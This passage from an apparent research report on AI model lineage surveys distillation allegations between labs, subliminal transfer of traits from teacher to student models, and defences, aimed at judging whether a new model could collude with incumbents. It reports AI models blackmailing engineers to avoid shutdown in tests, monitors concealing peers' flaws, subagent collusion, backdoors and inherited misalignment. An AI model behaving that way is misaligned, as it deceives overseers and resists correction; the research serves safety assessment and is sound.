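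The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much a student model learned. Researchers have tuned a capable model with 1,000 examples, and even the smallest count in the table is 150 times that. A developer might discard most of the answers it collected, or improve its model greatly with a few thousand of them. For a lineage record, Anthropic's most useful allegation is that Alibaba used Claude's written-out reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, because it identifies both the teacher and the students.

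The accused companies have said little publicly about the allegations. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported the February allegation a day later with no reply from any of the three. It also quoted commentators who thought the complaint odd from a company that had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its own use of books. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published in June. After the US agencies' advisory in September, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique used worldwide, according to *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (Xinhua, 2026).

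In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology official, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to train its new model, Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that researchers had pointed to the lack of evidence. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, dates that an outsider can check. Xia joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a world record, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

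The reply is convincing against the claim that Fable taught K3 from the beginning, but it does not rule out a short final stage of training on Fable's answers. The Olmo 3 team needed only about nine days for all of post-training, and fine-tuning on a few thousand answers can take far less.

Some models' release dates conflict with the advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies list a dozen models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had already released R1 in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have the dates wrong. Either way, an assessor should not copy the list into a lineage record without further evidence.

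Admissions involve much smaller numbers but more definite links. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and published its findings in November 2026. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) recounts that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers establish that particular research models were trained on the output of American models, but not that the companies' main products were.

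Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models overall. A US official told Reuters that the government considers it the main reason the gap with American models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, data and model design. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores cannot separate the effect of distillation from the effect of those advances.

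American developers also borrow from Chinese models. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers had launched products built on Chinese open models. The Chinese commerce ministry says that some American companies have disclosed distilling a large number of Chinese models. Documented cases include Nvidia's grader, its dataset written by Qwen3 and DeepSeek, and the Allen Institute's use of Qwen3-32B to help train Olmo 3. Most of this evidence consists of admissions, since many Chinese developers release their weights under licences that allow such use.

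A developer's nationality does not show whether its model is independent of a bloc. If Qwen models formed a bloc, a new American model might have been trained on their outputs, and a new Chinese model might have been trained mostly on Claude's. Nobody has measured what proportion of new models are trained on a competitor's outputs, and EconoTimes notes that the published figures on distillation campaigns against Claude do not show how common the practice is across China.

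The pattern may also change quickly. Anthropic said in October 2026 that, in early results from new safeguards, distillers could collect 90 to 99 per cent less data. If that holds, distillation from Claude may shape models trained after the change less than those trained earlier in the year.

### Shared text and text that models wrote

When a developer publishes its pretraining data, anyone can measure the overlap with another published collection. Nvidia releases much of its data, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one collection of 173 billion tokens of code, gathered from the code-sharing site GitHub up to 30 September 2025. Any model trained on it shares those tokens with Nvidia's models. Coding assistants were already common by that date, so the collection probably contains a good deal of code that models wrote.

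Most leading developers do not publish their training data. An assessor can still test whether a model continues passages from a known text word for word. If it does, the passages were in its training data, but well-known passages appear on thousands of sites, so the test may not show where they came from. A mistake that the new model shares with an existing model is more informative, especially if no human source contains it. For example, Claude 4 repeated falsehoods from Claude 3, and Anthropic could trace them because it had access to its own training data.

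References in technical reports can suggest which datasets to check. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another developer's model, cites Nvidia's pretraining and post-training collections, with access dates in August 2026. A citation might mean that the developer trained on the data, borrowed a method or only compared results. Until the developer says which, the link should be recorded as a possibility.

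Few developers say exactly what share of their pretraining text is synthetic. Microsoft did so in its December 2024 technical report on Phi-4, a small model built to test training on synthetic data. Synthetic data made up 40 per cent of the pretraining tokens, and web pages that models had rewritten made up another 15 per cent. Most models probably use less, and Phi-4 is now two years old, so its figures show only that such shares are feasible.

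The share of tokens can also understate the effect. When Nvidia's researchers added a synthetic collection of legal texts to the pretraining of a smaller model, the average score on a set of legal tests rose from 64.6 to 74.7. Another of the company's synthetic collections covers subjects including factual recall and "moral scenarios". A small set of examples about right and wrong might affect a model's choice between people and a bloc more than a much larger set about chemistry, so an assessor should ask what the synthetic text is about as well as how much there is.

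The synthetic share of the training data also doesn't capture every way a new model can learn from an existing one. A developer could train a new model to match an existing model's next-token probabilities over a trillion tokens of human writing and truthfully report that none of the text was synthetic.

Developers that avoid synthetic data still collect some from the web. The marketing software company Ahrefs ran an AI-text detector on 900,000 English-language pages that appeared in April 2025. It found some AI-written text on 74 per cent of them but classed only 2.5 per cent as entirely AI-written, so any estimate of "AI text on the web" depends heavily on the definition. Both figures cover only new pages, whereas pretraining data also includes decades of older ones, and developers filter out many low-quality pages. Detectors also make mistakes. Still, a developer that collects recent web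 text should assume that existing models wrote some of it.

### Who designed the post-training

A company can own a model without having decided what behavior its post-training rewards. It might use another developer's examples, practice tasks and grader, and add only a name and some standing instructions. For assessing the model's dispositions, the people who chose the examples and scoring matter more than the company that owns it.

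Technical reports usually name the developer's methods, and some list its tools. *Motif 3* cites Nvidia's datasets and two Nvidia libraries, one of tasks for training and testing agents and one of reinforcement learning software. Two developers that use the same software may reward different behaviour, but if they also use the same tasks and automatic checks, they reward the same behaviour at least on those tasks.

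Assessors should examine the grader especially closely, even if the developer wrote all the questions. They should ask for its name and version, the model it was trained from, and the instructions it followed. If the developer has published the grader, as Nvidia has, researchers can test it directly. They could give it pairs of answers, one reporting another model's misconduct and one concealing it, and see which it scores higher.

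A developer's statement that it designed its own post-training can be true but misleading, because an existing model may have written the practice tasks or the code that scores them, as Anthropic alleges Claude did for Alibaba. The training record should therefore name the people responsible for each decision and any model that helped them.

### A worked record for Nemotron 3.5 Super

Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Super, an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, in October 2026. The preliminary record below draws on the stages outlined in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) and on the lists of released models and data for earlier Nemotron models. The blanks are for an assessor to fill in from the full documentation, from tests or by asking Nvidia.

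| Question | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Probably Nemotron 3 Super | Inference from identical sizes, and from a first step that adapts an existing part of the network |
| Teacher | The next-larger Nemotron 3 model, for 1 trillion tokens; by size, this is Nemotron 3 Ultra | Admission, with the name inferred |
| State of the teacher | Blank: base model or finished assistant | None yet |
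| Grader | Blank | Nemotron 3 Super had a grader with Qwen3 in its name |
| Pretraining text | 25 trillion tokens, if the starting weights are as inferred | Admission about Nemotron 3 Super |
| Synthetic share | Blank | Nvidia released synthetic collections on code, logic and economics with Nemotron 3 Super |
| Models that wrote the synthetic text | Blank | Qwen3 and DeepSeek models wrote an earlier Nvidia dataset |
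| Midtraining on software tasks | Took place; source of the examples blank | Admission |
| Designer of post-training | Nvidia | Admission |
| Outside help with post-training | Blank | None yet |

If the first entry is right, the teacher was used for about 1 trillion of the model's first 26 trillion tokens, or roughly 4 per cent. That share understates the teacher's importance, because the distillation came after the original pretraining and so affected the weights later. An assessor can check the first entry by taking measurements on the base versions of both Super models, which Nvidia has released.

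How independent this entrant would be depends on which models were in the bloc. It would be less independent of a bloc that included Nemotron 3 Ultra, its teacher. For a bloc of Qwen and DeepSeek models, the record contains two possible routes of influence, the grader and the synthetic text, but neither is confirmed for this model.

The most important missing detail is whether the teacher, Nemotron 3 Ultra, was the base model or the finished assistant. Nvidia has released both, and only the finished assistant has a settled character to pass on. If the finished assistant was the teacher, the next question is whether its dispositions could have passed to the student along with its skills.

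## What a model inherits from the model it learns from

A student model can acquire a trait from its teacher through training data that has no visible connection with the trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect and demonstrated it with a model they had instructed to love owls. They had the model continue lists of numbers, discarded every output that was not a plain list in a fixed format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, this student named owls much more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

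The experiment also worked for other animals and for trees, and with teachers that wrote code or solved maths problems instead of listing numbers. More worryingly, misalignment transferred too. The team fine-tuned one teacher on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student trained on the remaining numbers still became misaligned. In a version closer to ordinary distillation, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the team kept only reasoning that looked harmless and reached the right answer. The student trained on this reasoning also gave misaligned answers to open questions, while students of aligned teachers did not.

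Cloud and colleagues looked for traces of the traits in the data by reading many examples themselves and using language models to classify them. Neither method reliably found any. A developer that checks a teacher model's answers for signs of bad behaviour could therefore find none and still train the behaviour into its own model.

The effect disappeared when the student and teacher had different base models. Numbers from a teacher built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of a student built on GPT-4.1 nano, but not those of a student built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The effect was also absent between most pairs of different GPT models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the *Nature* version of the paper, states the condition slightly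 more loosely, requiring base models that are the same or behave alike.

### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher did, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever those outputs are about. The version of their argument below is simplified, much like the single-step case in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026).

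Suppose that fine-tuning changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, while the student still has the weights they both started with. For a given input, J records how strongly each output responds to a change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student is trained to shrink the square of that difference, its first step is a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. Multiplying that step by Δ gives a positive number if the two changes point broadly the same way and a negative one if they point in opposite ways:

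Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so a training step never moves the student away from the teacher. It moves the student towards the teacher whenever the two models give different outputs for the same input, even if the input is a list of numbers and the difference came from training on owls.

An invented model with only two weights, a and b, shows how a student can pick up a trait from training on unrelated data. Both weights start at zero. The model outputs a + b on number prompts and a on animal prompts, where a higher value means a stronger preference for owls. Owl training raises the teacher's a to 1, so its number output also becomes 1. A student that starts at zero and is trained to output 1 on number prompts will raise both weights to 0.5, because both affect that output equally. Its preference for owls is then half the teacher's. If the student instead came from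 a different base model, one that outputs a − b on animal prompts, the same number training would still raise both weights to 0.5, but its preference for owls would stay at zero.

The theorem covers only one small step, whereas real training takes many. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds only near the shared start, and that later steps may stop following the teacher once it has moved far away. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied a full training run using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has one output for each digit and three spare outputs that stand for nothing. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It then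 recognised 55 per cent of real digits on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

The student's updates were only very slightly aligned with the direction that improves digit recognition, averaging 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. But the alignment was positive on 78 per cent of steps, and the small effects added up. When Kitkana and Arora removed the component in that direction from each update, the student matched the spare outputs just as well but recognised digits no better than chance.

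Several studies published in 2026 show that pretraining a separate base model protects a new model's independence less than the theorem and the failed transfers together suggested. Those earlier results suggested that only models built on an incumbent's weights, or on the same base model, would risk taking on its dispositions. If the developer of the sixth model in the opening example had pretrained its own base model, the new model could then learn mathematics or programming from an incumbent's answers without that risk, and an assessor could judge its independence largely from its starting weights.

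### Students with a different base model

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested which parts of "the same model" matter. It used Pythia, a set of small research models with versions that differ in starting weights, order of pretraining data, or both. In each run, a teacher with a favourite animal produced numbers, and a student trained on them. The table gives the share of runs in which the student's preference for that animal exceeded that of every comparison student, and the typical gain in those runs. OLMo is a separate family of models with its own design and pretraining text.

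| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

No shared property was necessary for transfer between models, though transfer within a single model was far stronger. Shared starting weights helped a good deal among the Pythia models but not among the OLMo models. Some effects were much larger than the medians. One pair of Pythia models with different starting weights and data order produced a gain of 61 points.

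Larger models show the same contrast. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes two students trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen2.5 teacher instructed to love cats. After training, the Qwen2.5 student named cats as its favourite in 57 to 80 per cent of answers. The other student, built on a model from Meta's Llama family, did so in only a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

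One explanation for the difference involves steering vectors, which are patterns that researchers can add to a model's internal activity to make it show a trait, such as a love of owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a vector taken from one model helps predict that model's number sequences more reliably than it helps predict another model's. Part of what the student learns therefore seems specific to the teacher's internal workings, and a student with different workings learns less of it.

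The amount of data also matters. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, first studied students that shared the teacher's base model. With 1,000 examples, the teacher's favourite animal stood out from all the alternatives for only 2 of the 16 animals tested, and a teacher that loved tigers might produce a student that preferred lions. With 40,000 examples, the teacher's favourite stood out for 14. They also instructed a teacher to be evil and had it write only numbers. Its students gave unsafe answers 11 per cent of the time after 10,000 examples and 34 per cent after 40,000, compared with 2 per cent for a student of the ordinary model.

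The team then trained a student built on Gemma, a Google model, on the output of a Qwen teacher. They gave the teacher standing instructions that it was Claude, GPT, Llama, Mistral or Qwen, and removed all such names from its output. After 20,000 examples, the student ranked the assigned identity first only when it was Qwen. Llama and Mistral came first by 50,000 examples, and Claude and GPT by 100,000. Preferences for animals and plants also grew with the amount of data, but they were weaker and noisier than when the teacher and student came from the same model family.

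The Gemma student ranked GPT first after learning from a Qwen model that had been told it was GPT, so a model can identify itself with one that had no part in its training. Asking a model who made it therefore may not reveal which model it learned from. The result also suggests that a small pilot can miss what full-scale distillation would pass on. The experiment stopped at 150,000 examples, about the smallest number of exchanges in Anthropic's allegations against Chinese developers, although conversations and number sequences are not directly comparable.

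Ordinary text seems to carry traits between model families more easily than lists of numbers do. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, from the research programme LASR Labs, describes asking Google's Gemma 3 12B to answer open-ended questions while filling its text with love for one of five subjects: Catholicism, the UK, New York City, Joseph Stalin or Ronald Reagan. The team filtered out anything that mentioned the subject, even indirectly, but students from the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families still came to favour it. The teacher had been told to express a feeling, and a filter can miss the associations that words carry, so this is weaker evidence about a teacher that is simply answering questions.

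In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of Llama models as teachers that gave opposite answers to American opinion surveys, with one following, for example, the majority view of Democrats and the other that of Republicans. Each teacher then answered 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, which covered common sense, academic subjects and school mathematics. Students built on Llama, Qwen and OLMo trained only on those answers. The students of opposed teachers then differed in their survey answers in the same direction as their teachers. This held for every test, every student and splits by party, education and religion, including on survey questions that the teachers had never trained on.

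### The imprinting experiment

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, October 2026) tested whether a student model would inherit its teacher's willingness to risk harming people to get a job done. That trait is closer to a decision to act against people than favourite animals or survey answers are.

They made two opposed teachers from one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, using 22 short scenarios that each end at a decision. They trained one teacher to make the choice that accepted a risk to people and the other to make the choice that avoided it. They measured the result with ManagerBench, a test in which an AI agent must choose between advancing its objective and avoiding a stated risk of human harm. The original model chose to avoid harm in 51 per cent of cases, the harm-accepting teacher in 25 per cent and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56 per cent. The training barely changed the teachers' scores on tests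 of knowledge and of refusing harmful requests, so an ordinary check of either one might not have revealed a problem.

The teachers then answered ordinary questions in science, mathematics and related subjects, from a pool of 16,364. Tang and Yen kept a question only if the original model, both opposed teachers and a fourth, neutrally trained version all answered it correctly. Each student therefore trained on the same questions, with correct answers and no harmful requests or refusals. The only intended difference was which teacher wrote the answers.

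The three students were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B and Mistral's Ministral-8B. All three improved on the knowledge test that most resembled their training data, and they also became more like their teacher in how often they avoided harm. Qwen2.5 avoided harm in 58.7 per cent of cases after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 31.0 per cent after learning from the harm-accepting one, a gap of 27.7 points. The gap was 23.5 points for Granite and smaller for Ministral. The two teachers differed by 31 points, so Qwen2.5 and Granite reproduced most of that difference.

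Granite's result matters more for the sixth model than Qwen2.5's, because Qwen2.5 comes from the same developer as the teachers and may share training data with them. But Granite could have learned from Qwen text earlier, which might have made the transfer easier, so an assessor would also want to know which models Granite had learned from.

Part of what the students inherited was general caution. ManagerBench includes comparison cases in which only property is at risk, and even there the students of the harm-avoiding teacher were less willing than untrained students to take the practical option. The effect did not extend to all safety behavior, since the students' scores did not consistently follow their teachers' on two tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests.

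The inherited attitude did affect how the students used tools. In another test, an agent's proper tool keeps failing and a harmful alternative is available. When the alternative's name made the harm obvious, the Qwen2.5 and Granite students of the harm-accepting teacher chose it more often than those of the harm-avoiding teacher. The results were less consistent when the name sounded harmless.

When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from a Mistral model, the effect was much weaker. The Ministral students still came out in the same order as their teachers, but by smaller margins, and the Granite students hardly differed. The two Mistral teachers were 27 points apart, so a lack of contrast between them probably does not fully explain the weaker effect. Tang and Yen did not identify the cause. A developer therefore cannot tell whether a teacher will pass on its dispositions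 to a particular student without testing that pair.

A student could inherit the attitude without reading anything its teacher wrote. In another experiment, the Qwen2.5 and Granite students answered 6,943 questions themselves, and a teacher supplied only its own probabilities for the words in their answers. The gap between students of opposed teachers was 7 points for Qwen2.5 and 9 for Granite. These probabilities give a student much more information than a grader does by marking a whole answer good or bad, so the result does not show how much an ordinary grader passes on.

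### Which words carry the disposition

Tang and Yen also looked for the words responsible. At each position in an answer, they checked whether the other teacher would have chosen a different next token. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, a 2026 study of number sequences, calls such positions divergence tokens. They made up about 2 per cent of positions in the imprinting data, and most were ordinary words that a human reader would not find suspicious. The harm-accepting teacher diverged on words such as "spread" and "rather", and the harm-avoiding teacher on words such as "hold" and "outcome".

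Ignoring divergence tokens during training removed most of the transfer in the study of number sequences, but only part of it with ordinary answers. The table compares this with the other remedies Tang and Yen tried. Each figure is the gap in harm avoidance, in percentage points, between students of two teachers. For the first three remedies, the teachers are the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting models. For preference training, they are the unmodified Qwen3 model and the harm-accepting model, which started closer together.

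| Remedy | Qwen2.5 student, before and after | Granite student, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring divergence tokens | 27.7 → 19.6 | 23.5 → 9.5 |
| Having Ministral rewrite the answers | 27.7 → 17.3 | 23.5 → 14.7 |
| Having Granite rewrite the answers | 27.7 → 26.5 | 23.5 → 7.3 |
| Later preference training on general safety data | 14.6 → 12.8 | 16.6 → 7.0 |
| Later preference training on cases like the test | 14.6 → 15.0 | 16.6 → 7.6 |

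Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens did not shrink the gap for Granite and barely changed it for Qwen2.5, so the divergence tokens account for part of the effect. But the students of the two teachers still differed significantly when the divergence tokens were ignored, so the rest of the signal must lie elsewhere, perhaps in differences too small to change which token a teacher ranks first.

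Rewriting failed for two reasons. When Qwen2.5 rewrote the answers, it kept some of the words on which the teachers had diverged, and the teachers still diverged on about two thirds of those. The rewriting model also added its own influence. Qwen2.5 students trained on the unmodified teacher's answers ended up 15 points less inclined to avoid harm than an untrained student when Ministral had rewritten the answers, and 19 points more inclined when Granite had. The lineage record should therefore include the rewriting model, which is in effect another teacher.

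Later preference training usually raised harm avoidance. After training on general safety data, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 66 per cent of cases, up from 28. The Granite student of the unmodified teacher reached 73 per cent, so some of the teacher's influence had survived, which a developer who looked only at the 66 per cent figure would miss. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data cut harm avoidance to between 3 and 8 per cent in every student and made the students more willing to comply with harmful requests.

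### What passes poorly, and what nobody has shown

Some behaviours hardly pass through a teacher's text. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, gave teachers a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. With the trigger present, the teachers refused at least 99 per cent of requests, while students that trained on the teachers' finished text refused at most 3 per cent. Students that trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token on everyday instructions refused between 19 and 85.5 per cent, although none of their training examples showed the backdoor.

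By contrast, some knowledge did pass to the student. When the team trained a teacher for a science test, a small student that learned from its answers to unrelated everyday questions improved from 50 to 57 per cent on that test, while a student of an ordinary teacher scored 49. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that a broad trait slightly changes almost all of a teacher's output, whereas a backdoor changes it only when the trigger appears. All their students belonged to the same model family as their teachers, so transfer to a rival's model may be even weaker.

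A bloc could depend on either kind of behaviour. If an incumbent sides with other models only when it receives a secret signal, a student trained on its ordinary answers would probably not learn to respond to that signal. If it tends to favour other models in general, that tendency might affect its ordinary answers and so pass on more easily. The attitude to harm in the imprinting study also appeared only in certain decisions, yet it reached students through science questions. Inheritance may depend mainly on whether a disposition changes the teacher's everyday wording, however rarely it affects what the teacher does.

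No published study appears to have shown that a student model inherits its teacher's tendency to side with other AIs. The case for expecting this rests on analogy with traits such as willingness to accept harm. Researchers could test it with Tang and Yen's design by training one teacher to report other models' misconduct and another to conceal it, having both answer the same science questions correctly, and checking whether their students differ in what they report.

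Most of the evidence also comes from teachers whose traits researchers had deliberately instilled, often with a single instruction. A trait that emerges during normal development might be weaker, or more deeply embedded. The best evidence on such traits comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026). It examined three behaviours that Google's Gemini model showed after supervised fine-tuning and that other models did not: expressing negative emotion, getting confused about the date, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. Engels and Nanda traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher model that had written the fine-tuning answers, but found that negative emotion depended less on the teacher.

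Nobody deliberately created a blackmailing teacher for an experiment, so unwanted dispositions can evidently pass between models in ordinary development. Blackmail for an AI's own ends is also closer than a love of owls to what a bloc might do. But Engels and Nanda studied only one developer's models, so their finding does not show how often a rival company's model would inherit such a trait.

### Reducing a teacher's influence

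Changing the teacher is the measure with the best evidence. Engels and Nanda removed the date confusion and the blackmail by replacing the teacher's answers to small sets of prompts with another model's answers. Deleting the same prompts did not remove these behaviours, presumably because the original teacher's other answers still conveyed them. Tang and Yen replaced some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unmodified model's, which raised harm avoidance without a significant loss of accuracy.

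A new teacher brings its own dispositions, so the replacement has to be a model the developer has better reason to trust. If the developer of the sixth model wants it to check the other five, none of those five is an ideal teacher. Splitting the questions among all five would dilute a disposition peculiar to one of them but not one they all share, and a bloc's members would share the disposition that matters most.

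Testing a candidate teacher first is worthwhile, but its behaviour is an imperfect guide to what its students will learn. Tang and colleagues made teachers that showed about equally strong preferences for an animal, but whose own training documents stated the preference either at the beginning or at the end. The teachers whose documents ended with the statement passed the preference on much more strongly. It is safer to train a trial student on each candidate's answers and compare the students. These trials should use as much data as the real training run, since small trials can miss a trait.

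The trial should test for related dispositions as well as the expected one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up traits similar to the teacher's, such as a liking for other animals in the same group as the one the teacher likes. All the students in the study had the same base model as their teacher. By analogy, a teacher that protects models in its own family might produce a student that is lenient towards AI models generally, though nobody has tested this.

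A developer can also limit what a new model picks up from its teacher. Training on finished text instead of token probabilities blocked most of the transfer of backdoors, but not of broader traits. Using fewer examples weakens hidden traits, but the new model probably also learns less of the skill the developer wanted. Filtering removes answers that openly express a disposition but leaves the rest of the signal in place.

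Other defences work during training. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting how far the student may move in a direction associated with a particular trait. In Kitkana and Arora's digit network, removing the aligned part of each update stopped transfer completely. Both methods require the developer to know which trait to block. This is less of an obstacle here, because the developer of the sixth model knows which trait it is worried about, siding with other AIs. But the developer would still need reliable examples of that behaviour to find the right direction, and neither defence has been shown to work on it.

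Liminal training, a less specific defence, did much worse. It holds the student close to its original outputs early on and then gradually releases it. In Kitkana and Arora's experiment, it delayed the transfer but reduced the student's final accuracy on digits only from 55 to 49 per cent. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a way to discover inherited traits without knowing them in advance, which succeeded on seven new tasks. The method relies on the teacher and student sharing their starting weights, so it may be less useful for a rival's model. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers still know comparatively little about how to prevent this kind of inheritance.

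If the student has already inherited a disposition, how much later training can change it depends on the method. In the survey experiment, supervised fine-tuning on a balanced set of opinions could bring even a strongly partisan model back to neutral. Preference training on the same set left it close to where it started, and some sequences that included reinforcement learning could not restore neutrality with any mixture of opinions. Tang and Yen's supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, made their students less careful about harm. Supervised fine-tuning seems to shift a model strongly toward whatever behavior its examples show, so the examples need to concern the disposition itself. For a new model, that would mean training on cases in which it can report or conceal another model's misconduct, then testing it on cases it has not seen.

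A developer can avoid all of these routes only by using no model as a teacher, rewriter or grader. It would then have to pay people for the examples and judgements that models now supply cheaply, and its model would still learn from much of the same human text as rival models.

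## What shared text and common training methods pass on

Two models can be alike even if neither learned anything from the other. Their developers may have pretrained them on much the same human writing and used similar methods to turn them into assistants. For either reason, a sixth model built without any help from the existing five could still respond to a bloc as they would.

### What people have written about machines and loyalty

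Most developers start by training on the same public web pages, books and code. Much of that writing is about taking sides, including praise for workers who won't inform on a colleague, praise for workers who expose fraud, and a century of stories about machines uniting against people. In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot", robots around the world revolt together. As the revolt begins, the factory's director plans to build robots of a different colour and language in each country so that they will hate one another. People who hope rival AIs would keep each other in check rely on a similar idea.

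When a base model continues a text about an AI assistant with a chance to deceive its owners, what it writes depends partly on what people have written about such assistants. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varying only the text about AI in their training data.

One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from the same kind of text after the team removed documents about AI or menacing non-human minds, about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. The last two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, that showed AIs in high-stakes situations misbehaving for one model and behaving well for the other. The team then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible actions. In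 one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it follow either the developers' specification or, secretly, the assistant's own values.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices in situations the added documents covered | Misaligned choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
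| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the figures of 45 and 51 could partly reflect small models often failing to understand the question. The falls to 9 and 6 per cent are much clearer evidence that text about AIs affects how a model behaves as an AI. The filtered model still chose the misaligned action fairly often. The filter left in writing about human ambition and loyalty, and the experiment doesn't show how much that writing contributed to those choices.

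### Whether later training removes the effect

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one pretrained on examples of well-behaved AIs. The model pretrained on extra examples of misbehaviour also chose it less often than the ordinary one. The team suggests that examples of bad conduct may make it easier for post-training to target that conduct.

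OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reported much weaker effects. OpenAI trained a model about the size of o4-mini on some of the same documents, then gave it reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the version trained on good examples still did best and the version trained on bad examples did worst. In more realistic conversations and agent tasks, the differences mostly disappeared.

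The documents depicted choices similar to the one an auditing model would face. In one, an AI monitor reports honestly on code written by a companion AI, and in another, a monitor stays silent about a flaw in a peer's code. One of OpenAI's agent tests measured collusion between subagents, which each carry out part of a larger task. The model trained on good examples did best on that test but worst on another, and the models' average scores across all the agent tests did not differ significantly. OpenAI used only 340 million tokens of these documents, about a sixteenth of what Tice and colleagues used, so training on more of them might have worked better.

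Anthropic had more success with documents of its own. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They concluded that post-training had covered conversations but hardly any tasks in which the model used tools, so in those tasks the model fell back on expectations about AIs from its pretraining text, probably including science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

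The team trained a base model on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its written account of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. OpenAI's later training included no safety examples, which may be why its models lost most of the effect. Anthropic's documents also described Claude specifically, in much more detail than a story about an invented AI would.

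If Kutasov and colleagues are right, shared pretraining text matters most in situations that post-training didn't cover. An invitation to join a bloc is probably one of them. During post-training, a model may have seen thousands of requests for malware but no message from another developer's model asking it to overlook a false test result. Six models with this same gap in their training would all rely on expectations drawn from similar text.

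### A common recipe for assistants

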